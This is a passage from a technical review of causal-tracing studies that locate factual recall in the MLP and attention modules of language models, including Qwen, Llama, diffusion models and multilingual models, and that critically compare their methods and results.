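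This rules out the assembly of multi-token names as a complete explanation, but it does not show that attention recalls the fact. An attention module reads the token at its own position as well as earlier ones, so if nothing precedes the subject in the prompt, the module's output at the subject depends only on that token's hidden state. Restoring that output gives the corrupted run some clean information about the subject's identity, which later MLP modules could use. The restoration effect may therefore measure how much of this information passes through attention, which could well be more in Qwen than in Llama. Repeating the severing test on these single-token prompts would help settle this, but Choe and colleagues report only restoration for them.

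In all four models, restoration at the token right after the subject had a stronger effect than usual when the subject was a single token. Choe and colleagues suggest that a longer name gives the model several positions at which to build up information about the subject, whereas with a one-token name some of this processing has to happen at the next token. If they are right, the importance of the last subject token depends partly on how the tokeniser splits names.

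The group recommends that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLP modules. However, Park and Jo edited MLP modules in layers 7 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and succeeded when the new answer was a single token. Their success shows that editing Qwen doesn't require switching to attention, but it doesn't show that recall happens in the MLP modules, because edits can work in places where a model doesn't store the fact.

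### Models that break the family pattern

The contrast between Qwen and the other families is less clear across all 17 models than in the four in the main text. The table lists the early modules that Choe and colleagues single out in each test.

| Model | Restoration | Knockout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | MLP |
| GPT-2 Large | MLP and attention | Not described separately |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B | MLP | MLP |
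| Llama-3.2-3B | MLP | Attention |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | Attention |
| Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B | MLP and attention | Attention in most |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MLP and attention | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MLP and attention | MLP and attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MLP | MLP |

Llama-3.2-3B is the hardest model to classify. Restoration shows the usual early MLP effect and no clear effect of attention, but knocking out early attention causes a clear drop in the objects rate. Choe and colleagues take this to mean that the model recalls facts mainly in early attention. By the knockout test, which they trust most, this Llama model belongs with Qwen, so the models no longer divide by family.

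The result makes more sense if knockout and restoration detect different things. Llama-3.2-3B may need early attention to identify a subject, even if restoring that attention alone isn't enough to recover the answer in a noisy run. If so, the knockout results for Qwen don't confirm the restoration results, even where both point to attention.

For the 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen model, the group calls the knockout results inconsistent and leaves them for future work. GPT-2 Large is a different kind of exception, because it shows strong early attention under restoration even though it shares its basic design with the other GPT-2 models. If size alone can produce the effect in one member of a family but not in its neighbours, one or two models from each family are not enough to show convincingly that two families differ. Enough Qwen models show unusually strong early attention to support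 that finding, but too few show early attention with a stronger effect than the MLPs.

### Explanations that failed

Choe and colleagues also looked for a design feature that could explain the difference. They compared seven models. The table below groups these into five rows because the distilled Qwen models have the same dimensions as ordinary Qwen models of the same size.

| Model | MLP width | Attention heads, all layers | Vocabulary, in tokens | Main early module, as classified by the group |
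|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | MLP |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | MLP |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | MLP |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and distilled version | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B and distilled version | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | Attention |

Neither MLP width nor the number of attention heads separates the two groups. Both Qwen widths lie between those of the two Llama models, and the smaller Qwen models have the fewest heads in the table while the larger ones have the most.

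Another possible explanation for the Qwen pattern was grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share part of their computation. GPT-2 XL doesn't use it, but all the Llama and Qwen models in the table do, and they show different patterns, so it can't produce the Qwen pattern by itself.

The case against vocabulary size as the explanation is weaker. Choe and colleagues argue that Llama's vocabulary is comparable to Qwen's, yet Llama behaves like GPT-2. In their table, however, all the models with vocabularies above 150,000 tokens are in the attention group and all the others are in the MLP group, so these figures alone can't rule out a threshold between the two groups. GPT-2 Large is better evidence against vocabulary size, because it shows strong early attention despite its much smaller vocabulary.

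The families also differ in training data and many other respects, so none of these comparisons can separate the effect of a feature that all Qwen models share from the effect of anything else they share. The classification in the last column is also debatable, since the appendix says that attention and MLP modules contribute jointly in both 14-billion-parameter models. Choe and colleagues conclude that no single feature explains the pattern and suspect that design and training interact.

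Their results count more strongly against Meng and colleagues' suggestion that early attention comes from having few layers. Restoration shows no clear early attention effect in GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, GPT-2 Medium, with 24, or Llama-3.2-3B, with 28. The GPT-2 Small result is especially strong evidence because a ten-layer window covers 83% of the model and should capture almost any attention that matters. Restoration does show the effect in GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 48, the same number as GPT-2 XL. It also shows a strong effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers like Llama-3.2-3B.

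## Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo 2 on a common scale

Choe and colleagues compared heatmaps of raw effects, which cannot show whether the early site recovers more of the answer in one family than in another. Two studies from 2026 report the normalised indirect effect instead. Park and Jo traced Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 alongside two language models of a different type, and *Moir* covers OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

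### Two ordinary models and two diffusion models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it, as GPT-2 does. LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B are masked diffusion language models. They learn to fill in a random share of a text's tokens, hidden behind a mask token, using the words on both sides. To generate text, they start with a row of masks and replace them over several steps. Park and Jo paired LLaDA with Llama and Dream with Qwen because the models in each pair have the same number of layers and about the same number of weights. Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, while LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

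The diffusion models provide a new test of the claim about token position. In GPT-2 XL, "le" is the first token that can reflect the whole name "Space Needle", which is an obvious reason for recall to start there. In a diffusion model, every token can attend to every other token, so "Space" can also reflect the whole name, and "le" can reflect the later words "is in downtown". If the early site still appears at the last subject token, the one-way flow of information in autoregressive models can't be the only reason.

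Park and Jo kept the original settings where they could: noise at three standard deviations, single hidden states, and ten-layer windows for MLP and attention outputs. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. They traced a single pass through the model because filling in the masks step by step would have mixed the contributions of different steps. For all four models, they used only facts with single-token answers.

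The same two sites appeared in all four models. The early site, at the last subject token, showed mainly MLP effects, and the late site, where the model produces its answer, showed mainly attention effects. Qwen and Dream also had a weaker early attention effect, as Choe and colleagues would predict for Qwen. Dream adds little independent support because it was initialized from Qwen's weights. Park and Jo present the traces as heatmaps and do not list the peak layers.

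An appendix adds three more pairs. The new autoregressive models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Medium, both have their strongest effect at the last subject token. So do DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model adapted from Llama-2-7B, and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with additional alignment training. DiffuGPT-m, adapted from GPT-2 Medium, instead peaks at the first subject token, though still in the early layers. This is less surprising than it would be in an autoregressive model, because DiffuGPT-m's first subject token can attend to the whole name.

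LLaDA is the best evidence that the last subject token can matter without one-way attention because, unlike most of these diffusion models, it could not have inherited its early site from an autoregressive model. But LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 share their original training, so the evidence comes from only one training run.

### Confidence and the height of the peak

Park and Jo suspected that facts might show a clearer early site when the model is more confident of the answer. They sorted each model's facts by clean probability, divided them into thirds, and calculated the peak for each third.

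| Model | Mean clean probability | Middle third | Peak, lowest third | Peak, middle third | Peak, highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.35 to 0.59 | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.70 | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

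The peak stayed in the same location across confidence levels, but its height varied. The most confident third had the highest peak in all four models, but the middle third had the lowest peak in three of them.

The thirds are not comparable between models because they cover different ranges of probability. Llama's highest third starts at 0.91 and Qwen's at 0.59, so Llama's higher peak there (85.9% versus 77.0%) may only reflect its greater confidence. Park and Jo therefore also grouped facts into nine bins of equal width, from 0.1 to 1. Qwen had a higher peak than Llama in seven of the nine bins, including the one from 0.8 to 0.9 (85% versus 66%). Some bins are small, with as few as 32 facts for Llama, and the facts in a bin differ between models.

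In every bin, the diffusion model had a lower peak than its autoregressive partner. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% of Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Lower confidence therefore doesn't explain the difference. Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

However, matching the clean probability does not equalize how badly the noise disrupts each model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. An invented example illustrates the problem using log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], which keep changing when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. In each row, restoration recovers 70% of the gap in log-odds.

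| Clean probability | Gap in log-odds | Normalised effect in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 79% |
| 27% | 6 | 21% |
| 50% | 3 | 53% |
| 50% | 8 | 17% |

The first two rows show that a fact the model predicts confidently can have a much higher peak than one it predicts less confidently, even if restoration works equally well for both. The last two rows have the same clean probability, but the row with stronger disruption has the lower peak. If noise disrupts LLaDA more than Llama, LLaDA's peak would be lower for this reason alone. Park and Jo publish no corrupted probabilities, so this remains possible.

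### How widely the diffusion models spread recall

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* tests LLaDA differently, replacing the subject with mask tokens, which the model was trained on, and restoring all of the subject's tokens together. Restoring layers 0 to 8 at these tokens gave a normalised effect of 0.936. Restoring only the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 gave 0.781, and adding the attention output of layer 0 raised this to 0.943. No single MLP layer gave more than about 0.03.

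Restoring enough of LLaDA's early layers at enough tokens can bring back nearly the whole answer. This fits Park and Jo's conclusion that recall in LLaDA involves several positions. It also means that part of the difference between LLaDA and Llama may come from restoring only one token at a time. The two LLaDA studies corrupt the subject in different ways, so their figures can't be used to estimate how large that part is.

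They also differ on early attention. Park and Jo mention it only for Qwen and Dream, but the masking study found an effect of 0.238 for the attention output of layer 0 in LLaDA. In that layer, 84% of the effect remained when the subject's tokens could attend only to the words expressing the relation, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. Early attention in LLaDA therefore seems to give the subject's tokens information about the relation more than it combines the parts of the name. In Qwen2.5 it can't do this for a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown", because the relation comes after the subject. Early attention effects that look alike on a heatmap may therefore reflect different processes in the two kinds of model.

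A third trace of LLaDA appears to contradict the first two. *TimeROME-DLM* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) restored one layer at one generation step, whereas the other two studies restored module outputs at several layers together. It found the strongest effect in hidden states at layers 8 to 19 of LLaDA-8B-Base, with much smaller effects for MLP and attention outputs, and concluded that the early MLP site disappears in diffusion models. Restoring single module outputs had little effect in GPT-2 XL too, so the weak effects in LLaDA are not evidence against an early MLP site. The trace also averages only eight facts, from a benchmark of fictitious biographies.

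### Checks with gradients, knockout and edits

Park and Jo tested whether their results for LLaDA and Dream depended on causal tracing. Their first check used gradients, which indicate how much the answer's log-probability would change if an MLP output changed slightly. For the MLP output m at token i and layer l, they calculated a score:

α(i, l) = Σₕ mₕ(i, l) × ∂ log P(o) / ∂mₕ(i, l)

Here o is the correct object and h runs over the components of the vector. They averaged the absolute value of this score over facts so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel. The score was highest at the last subject token.

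Their second check was a knockout at that token. They zeroed the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers in an otherwise clean run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct object fell. This test is more direct than Choe and colleagues' objects rate because it measures the correct answer itself.

| Comparison with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.90 | 0.98 |
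| MLP knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The figures are rank correlations across layers, where 1 means two methods rank the layers in the same order. The first two rows suggest that the early-to-middle MLP modules are necessary for producing the answer and sufficient to recover much of it.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Park and Jo averaged the gradient scores over ten-layer windows to match the other two methods. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, and a model with about 30 layers has room for only three windows that don't overlap. Two curves that both decline towards the upper layers would correlate strongly even if their peaks were several layers apart. The checks don't cover attention, so they support the claim about the depth of the MLP effect but can't show that it is larger than the attention effect. Park and Jo did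 not run either check on Llama or Qwen.

For the third row, they edited four neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how often the model produced the new answer. In Dream, edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined, so tracing poorly predicted where editing would succeed.

### Hidden states in OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

*Moir* is mainly about editing facts without damaging a model's other abilities, and it uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. It covers the base and instruct versions of three models. A base model is trained on large amounts of text, and its instruct version is then trained further to follow requests, a stage called post-training. The training data for one of the three models, OLMo 2, is public.

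The study traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each model, using the usual noise of three standard deviations and restoring one hidden state at a time. It counted a prompt as valid if the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.01. This is much weaker than requiring the model to answer correctly, because a prompt passes even if noise only reduces the correct answer's probability from 3% to 1%.

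| Model | Layers | Valid prompts | Peak layer | Peak effect | Tenth-highest effect, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 32 | 52 | 11 | 0.340 | 70% |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruct | 32 | 51 | 12 | 0.308 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 62 | 4 | 0.283 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 32 | 58 | 4 | 0.338 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 48 | 8 | 0.831 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 36 | 41 | 14 | 1.115 | 63% |

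These effects are for the last subject token. The final column is based on the paper's list of each model's ten strongest layers. A low percentage means the effect drops quickly away from the peak.

*Moir* describes Qwen3 as the model with the sharpest concentration of facts, with effects above 0.8 from layer 8 to layer 17, but its table shows effects below 0.8 in four of those ten layers. More importantly, a peak can be high without being narrow. The base version of Qwen3 has the flattest curve of the six models relative to its peak, since its tenth-strongest layer reaches 75% of the maximum. Only the instruct version of Llama has a clearly narrow peak.

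A wide plateau is unsurprising in a trace of hidden states, because useful information that one layer adds to the running sum can remain there through many later layers. The curves also can't separate the effects of MLP and attention modules. *Moir* uses the curves to choose MLP modules for editing, so it assumes the MLP part of the original finding without testing it.

The curves are more useful for the claim about depth. OLMo 2 peaks about a third of the way up, as GPT-2 XL does, while Llama 3.1 peaks much earlier, at layer 4. But the peak layer varies within the Llama 3 family. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules, rather than facts about named things, in Llama-3-8B. The effect was again strongest at the last subject token, but it peaked at layers 7 to 9 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule and layers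 15 and 16 for specific instances of it.

### How an effect can exceed 1

A normalised effect can exceed 1, as 1.115 does, because the restored run can give the correct answer a higher probability than the clean run does. In the restored run, one token of the name is clean but the others are still noisy. If a clean "Space" makes "Houston" slightly more likely, noise on that token removes some competition, and a clean state at "le" may then raise "Seattle" above its original probability.

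Other studies show the same thing on a smaller scale. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports values up to 1.012 for LLaDA. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) normalises its effects by a different reference run and also notes that this run is not an upper limit.

With few prompts, a single fact can also distort the average. For example, a fact might have a clean probability of 3%, a corrupted probability of 1% and a restored probability of 21%. Restoration raises the probability by 20 points, and the original gap was 2 points, so the normalised effect is 10. If one of the 41 valid prompts for the instruct version of Qwen3 had this effect, removing it would lower the average from 1.115 to 0.89. *Moir* does not publish the values for individual facts, but its validity threshold allows gaps smaller than 2 points.

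It is risky to compare the height of the peaks in *Moir* with those in Park and Jo, even though both studies use the same formula. In Park and Jo's results, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 reach broadly similar peaks, between 65% and 86% in every third. In *Moir*, Llama 3.1 reaches only 28% to 34%, while Qwen3 reaches 83% to 112%. The newer model versions might explain some of this, but the samples also differ. Park and Jo traced facts that each model completes correctly, whereas *Moir* accepted any fact whose probability dropped enough. Park and Jo also do not say whether the peaks in their tables come from hidden states or from windows of MLP outputs. Both studies can still be used to rank layers within one model, but the gap between 34% for Llama 3.1 and 86% for Llama 3 is weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

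### Base and instruct versions

Most of the models in *Moir* and in Park and Jo's main experiments were post-trained, but the original GPT-2 XL was not. If post-training moved the early site, it could explain some of the differences from the original finding.

The peaks hardly move between the base and instruct versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The shift from layer 11 to layer 12 in OLMo 2 is negligible, because the effects at these two layers differ by less than 0.02 in both versions. Llama 3.1 peaks at layer 4 in both versions, but the effect falls faster after the peak in the instruct model. At layer 8, it is 0.220 in the base model and 0.123 in the instruct model.

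Qwen3 appears to change much more, from layer 8 to layer 14. But both versions have strong effects in both regions:

| Layer | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.831 | 0.808 |
| 9 | 0.717 | 0.745 |
| 14 | 0.695 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 0.687 | 1.02 |

The effect near layer 8 stays almost the same, and the one near layers 14 and 15 grows until it is larger, so saying that the site moved would be misleading. The growth could be real or come from a few facts with small gaps. The valid prompts may also differ between the two versions, and tracing both on the same prompts would remove that problem.

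Across the three families, 162 of 300 prompts were valid for the base models and 150 for the instruct models. This small difference could be chance, but post-training can reduce factual recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked the base and instruct versions of a model to list every correct object for a given subject and relation. The base version, given text to complete, scored 0.6836, and the instruct version, prompted through its chat interface, scored 0.5681. They attribute the drop to the model's weights rather than to the difference in prompting.

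Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models more directly. Their prompts asked whether a statement is true, using pairs that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one hidden state at a time from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". This avoids noise, but it tests whether the model recognises a fact rather than whether it can produce the missing object.

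For Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated this at every layer and token, and the maps for the base and instruct versions had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven datasets. They report similarly high correlations for Mistral-7B. The correlations are high partly because they set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, and the zeros that two maps share raise the correlation. On a scale from 0 to 1, individual values still differed by up to 0.5. The study is good evidence that post-training leaves the broad pattern in place, but it could easily miss a shift of a few layers.

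Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the base and post-trained versions. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old way of representing facts usable while adding new ways, so two models can have similar traces even if their hidden states differ.

Attention in the later layers may change even less. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. The ten strongest answer-retrieving heads in the late layers had an average effect of 0.118 in one version and 0.117 in the other. Neither this study nor the one by Du and colleagues compares the base and instruct versions of Qwen3, the only one of the three models in *Moir* whose peak changed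 substantially after post-training.

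## Multilingual models: EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5

The studies above traced Llama and Qwen with English prompts, although both can answer in many languages. The capital of France is the same in Russian or Korean, but the country's name, its tokens and the word order all change. If the early site is a general feature of factual recall, it should appear despite these changes. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three multilingual models, with GPT-2 XL in English as a reference.

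### Three models and eleven languages

EuroLLM and XGLM are autoregressive, like GPT-2. mT5 has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the prompt, with a marker in place of the missing object, and each prompt token can attend to every other. The decoder then generates the object one token at a time, using additional cross-attention modules to access the encoder's output.

| Model | Weights | Layers | Restoration window | Training languages |
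|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 42 | 5 layers | 35 |
| XGLM | 7.5 billion | 32 | 4 layers | 30 |
| mT5-xl | 3.7 billion | 24 in the encoder, 24 in the decoder | 3 layers | 101 |

The window covers about 12% of the layers in each model, and the noise is the usual three standard deviations. Fierro and colleagues measured indirect effects on the answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, because they found that probabilities exaggerate the effect at some tokens. Their effects are therefore on a different scale from GPT-2 XL's AIE, which is in percentage points.

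The facts come from mParaRel, a machine-translated version of ParaRel, the collection Meng and colleagues used to build CounterFact. For each fact, the group tried all suitable phrasings and kept the fact if the model gave the correct object for at least one of them. They dropped prompts that contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by". The table shows how many facts remained. An asterisk marks samples the group considered too small to analyse.

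| Language | EuroLLM | XGLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,332 | 1,812 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | 1,913 | 1,380 | 1,192 |
| Arabic | 1,790 | 811 | 488 |
| Russian | 1,680 | 830 | 683 |
| Ukrainian | 1,244 | 213 | 456 |
| Turkish | 799 | 418 | 1,058 |
| Vietnamese | 779 | 1,646 | 993 |
| Korean | 308 | 116* | 630 |
| Hebrew | 107* | 13* | 565 |
| Persian | 31* | 7* | 406 |
| Japanese | 42* | 6* | 358 |

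This leaves eight languages for EuroLLM, seven for XGLM and all eleven for mT5. Some languages are missing because neither EuroLLM nor XGLM was trained on Hebrew or Persian. XGLM was trained on Japanese, yet it completed only 6 of 1,790 prompts correctly. Word order may be part of the reason. An autoregressive model needs a prompt that stops just before the object, but a Japanese sentence normally ends with the verb, so the usable phrasings are few and probably awkward. mT5 can fill a gap anywhere in the sentence, and it completed 358 Japanese prompts.

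The samples also contain different facts in different languages. For most languages, the group started from facts that mParaRel has in every language, but for the autoregressive models it had to drop this condition in Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Persian. The models then answered different subsets correctly in each language. The 213 facts that XGLM recalls in Ukrainian are probably easier or more famous than most of the 1,812 it recalls in English, so an apparent difference between two languages could be due to the facts sampled.

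### An early site in two of the three models

EuroLLM shows the familiar early site, with a strong effect of MLP outputs.

In mT5, MLP outputs at the last subject token also had a strong effect, but the effect spanned all the encoder's layers. The result is further evidence that the last subject token can matter without one-way attention, although the first subject token had almost as much effect. That is unsurprising because, as in the diffusion models, the first token of a name can reflect the whole name.

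The architecture may also explain why the site is so wide. In an autoregressive model, tokens at the end of the prompt attend to the subject's hidden states layer by layer, so whatever an MLP module adds at the subject after that cannot affect the answer. mT5's decoder attends only to the encoder's final output, so a contribution from the encoder's last layer can reach the answer as easily as one from its first, and there is no pressure during training for recall to happen in the early layers. Fierro and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the site in GPT-2 XL is early partly because later tokens have to attend to it.

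XGLM has no early site. Neither MLP outputs nor attention outputs at the subject had a strong effect, even for English prompts.

This result fits poorly with the paper's summary, which calls the early MLP site "consistent across models". The introduction is more precise, naming only EuroLLM and mT5. The claim about MLP modules at the last subject token held in two of the three models, but in only one of the two with a GPT-2-like design. Citing the paper as a clean replication in multilingual models therefore means relying on the summary sentence.

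### Why XGLM might differ

Fierro and colleagues do not explain the missing site, so what follows is conjecture, although their data make some explanations unlikely.

The site is missing in English too, so multilingual prompts can't be the cause. Lack of knowledge can't explain it either, because the tracing covered only the 44% of English prompts that XGLM completed correctly. The noise must also have been strong enough to disrupt the model, because otherwise restoring activations at the end of the prompt could not have had a strong effect.

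An unusual design is also unlikely to explain why XGLM lacks the early site. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), which introduced XGLM, describes its architecture as similar to that of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The 7.5-billion-weight version has 32 layers, as many as Llama-3-8B, which has an early site. XGLM's vocabulary is larger than GPT-3's, so it may split some names into fewer tokens, and Choe and colleagues found that one-token names shift part of the effect to the next token. However, EuroLLM and mT5 also need vocabularies that cover dozens of languages, and both have the early site.

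More plausibly, XGLM does process the subject with MLP modules but spreads the work over so many layers that no four-layer window has much effect. The original ten-layer windows would cover 31% of XGLM's layers. Short windows can't be the whole explanation, since three layers were enough in mT5, but they would miss more in a model whose recall is spread over more layers.

XGLM's early layers might also pass the subject's name along without looking much up, with modules at the end of the prompt doing the recall. One of the group's other experiments is compatible with both possibilities. They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject's tokens, six layers at a time in XGLM, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In all three models, it fell most when they blocked attention in the later layers. XGLM therefore still needs something from the subject's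 position in its later layers, but this could be either an enriched representation of the subject or little more than its identity.

The severing test could help to separate these accounts. If a clean state in an early layer of XGLM loses its effect when the MLP modules above it stay corrupted, XGLM has an early site, but a diffuse one. Tracing XGLM again with ten-layer windows would be simpler. Until someone runs either test, "no early site" means only that XGLM has no concentrated early site.

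### MLP modules at the late site

In GPT-2 XL, attention dominates at the last token of the prompt. In all three multilingual models, Fierro and colleagues found strong effects of both attention and MLP outputs at that token, just before the final layers. This difference from GPT-2 XL is more consistent across the three models than any result at the early site.

A large effect of late MLP outputs does not show that MLP modules recall the answer. By that stage of the clean run, attention may already have brought the answer to the last token, and the clean MLP outputs may simply reflect it. To find out which module produces the answer first, the group used a test from Geva and colleagues. It multiplies a module's output at the last token by the model's embedding matrix E, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If o is the token that the model finally outputs, then an extraction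 event occurs at layer l when

- for attention: argmax E·a(l) = o
- for the MLP module: argmax E·m(l) = o

The extraction rate is the share of prompts for which a module extracts the answer at a given layer. In EuroLLM and XGLM, MLP modules had prominent extraction rates. For most languages, they often produced the answer before any attention module had, so they were not just repeating what attention had already extracted. In English, however, attention dominated, as it does in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, with peaks at layers 19 and 22, and MLP modules played a secondary role.

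The English result shows that at least part of the contrast with GPT-2 XL comes from the language of the prompt. With the same weights, the test points to attention for one language and MLP modules for others.

One possible reason is translation. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converted the hidden state of the prompt's last token into a ranking of tokens at each of Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer ranked first on average at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. Patching experiments suggested that the model switches to the language of the prompt mainly in the MLP modules of layers 22 to 27.

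If EuroLLM works in the same way, attention might bring "Germany" to the last token and an MLP module might then turn it into "Alemania". The extraction test would count an extraction only for the MLP module, because the model outputs "Alemania" rather than "Germany". English prompts don't need this translation step, which would explain why attention dominates for them.

Fierro and colleagues' evidence fits this account poorly. They took the last token's hidden state from an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", and inserted it at the same layer into a run on a Spanish prompt about Germany, "La capital de Alemania es". If the English state represented Paris before the model had settled on a language, the Spanish run should sometimes end in "París". Across the ten languages they paired with English, this kind of answer appeared in at most 7% of cases in EuroLLM and 9% in XGLM. The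 model much more often gave the English name of the capital from the Spanish prompt, "Berlin". EuroLLM did this in 34% of the pairs with Spanish and 76% of those with Korean.

The inserted state apparently carried an instruction, roughly "name the capital, in English", which the later layers applied to the subject in the prompt. On this reading, the language is selected before the answer, whereas Lu and colleagues place that step after it. The models differ, and the experiment is not decisive, because inserting an English state also removes any cue at the last token that the answer should be in Spanish. Translation is still only a reasonable guess about what the late MLP modules in EuroLLM and XGLM do.

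### How consistent is the pattern across languages?

Fierro and colleagues describe the traces within each model as highly consistent across languages. The late site stays in the same place, although its end point varies slightly in EuroLLM. The missing early site in XGLM also fits this pattern, since the three models differ from each other much more than languages differ within any one model.

This is a judgement from heatmaps, without a numerical measure of similarity. The group reports samples of 500 to 1,000 facts per language, but several of those it analysed are smaller, such as the 308 Korean facts for EuroLLM. A moderate shift in one language could go unnoticed. Extraction rates did vary between languages, which the group attributes to its strict rule of counting only the top-ranked token.

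Two later studies found similar consistency in other models. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, traced Llama-3-8B on 100 facts in English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. In all six languages, the effect was strong at the last subject token in the early layers, and MLP outputs mattered more than attention outputs. They say this agrees with Meng and colleagues about "mid-layer" modules, but they describe the effect as occurring in early layers, and they chose layers 4 to 8 of 32 for editing. Their result matches the early-layer peak that *Moir* found in Llama 3.1 better than it matches the result for GPT-2 XL.

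Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, traced four larger models: Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B. They prompted the models in several European languages for the capitals of countries. Each model had one site at the subject in the middle layers and another later on, and the layers were similar across languages. This consistency does not seem to depend on deliberately multilingual training, since the models range from Aya, whose developers trained it on 23 languages, to Gemma, which the paper lists as trained only on English.

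The study is weaker evidence for the other claims because it traced hidden states rather than separate modules and covers a single relation. Names also split into different numbers of tokens in different languages, so Schut and colleagues had to align the traces by rough rules. They added enough noise to push the answer's probability below a set threshold, which can take more noise in languages where a model is more confident. These differences make the height of a peak harder to compare across languages than its location.

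### The same place, but perhaps not the same memory

Even if Hindi and English prompts produce the same trace, the model may not store each fact once and use it in both languages. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B using only English prompts, then asked about the same facts in other languages. With AlphaEdit, a method that changes several MLP modules, the model preferred the new answer in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

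They edited layers 16 to 20, well above the early site that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3, so these failures say little about that site directly. A second measurement covers every layer. It concerns the vector k that enters the second matrix of an MLP module at the last subject token, which is the vector that a ROME edit uses to recognise a subject. For an English name with vector k₁ and the same name in another language with vector k₂, they calculated

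α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

where C describes how such vectors are distributed over ordinary text. If α is 1, the foreign name triggers an English edit at full strength, and if it is 0, the edit has no effect on it. For German, α peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 at every layer, including the early ones. The MLP modules at the early site therefore receive very different input for an English name and its Hindi equivalent.

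This is compatible with the "Berlin" experiment, in which a state from an English prompt could pick out the right fact about a subject named in another language. That experiment tests the information the model has assembled at the subject by the time the last token reads it, which does seem to be largely shared between languages, whereas the α values describe the earlier inputs to the MLP modules. A model could recognise "Germany" and its Hindi name through separate patterns in the same weight matrix and still produce much the same representation of the country. Causal tracing would then show one early site for both languages, even though correcting the fact in English would leave the Hindi version mostly unchanged.

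## Pythia, model size and spread across layers

Several of the newer models, including OLMo 2 and Qwen3, have wide plateaus instead of the narrow peaks one might expect, and in mT5 the early site covers the whole encoder. These results don't establish that larger models spread recall over more layers than GPT-2 XL does, because "spread" has several meanings and few studies have tested any of them against model size.

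### What "spread" can mean

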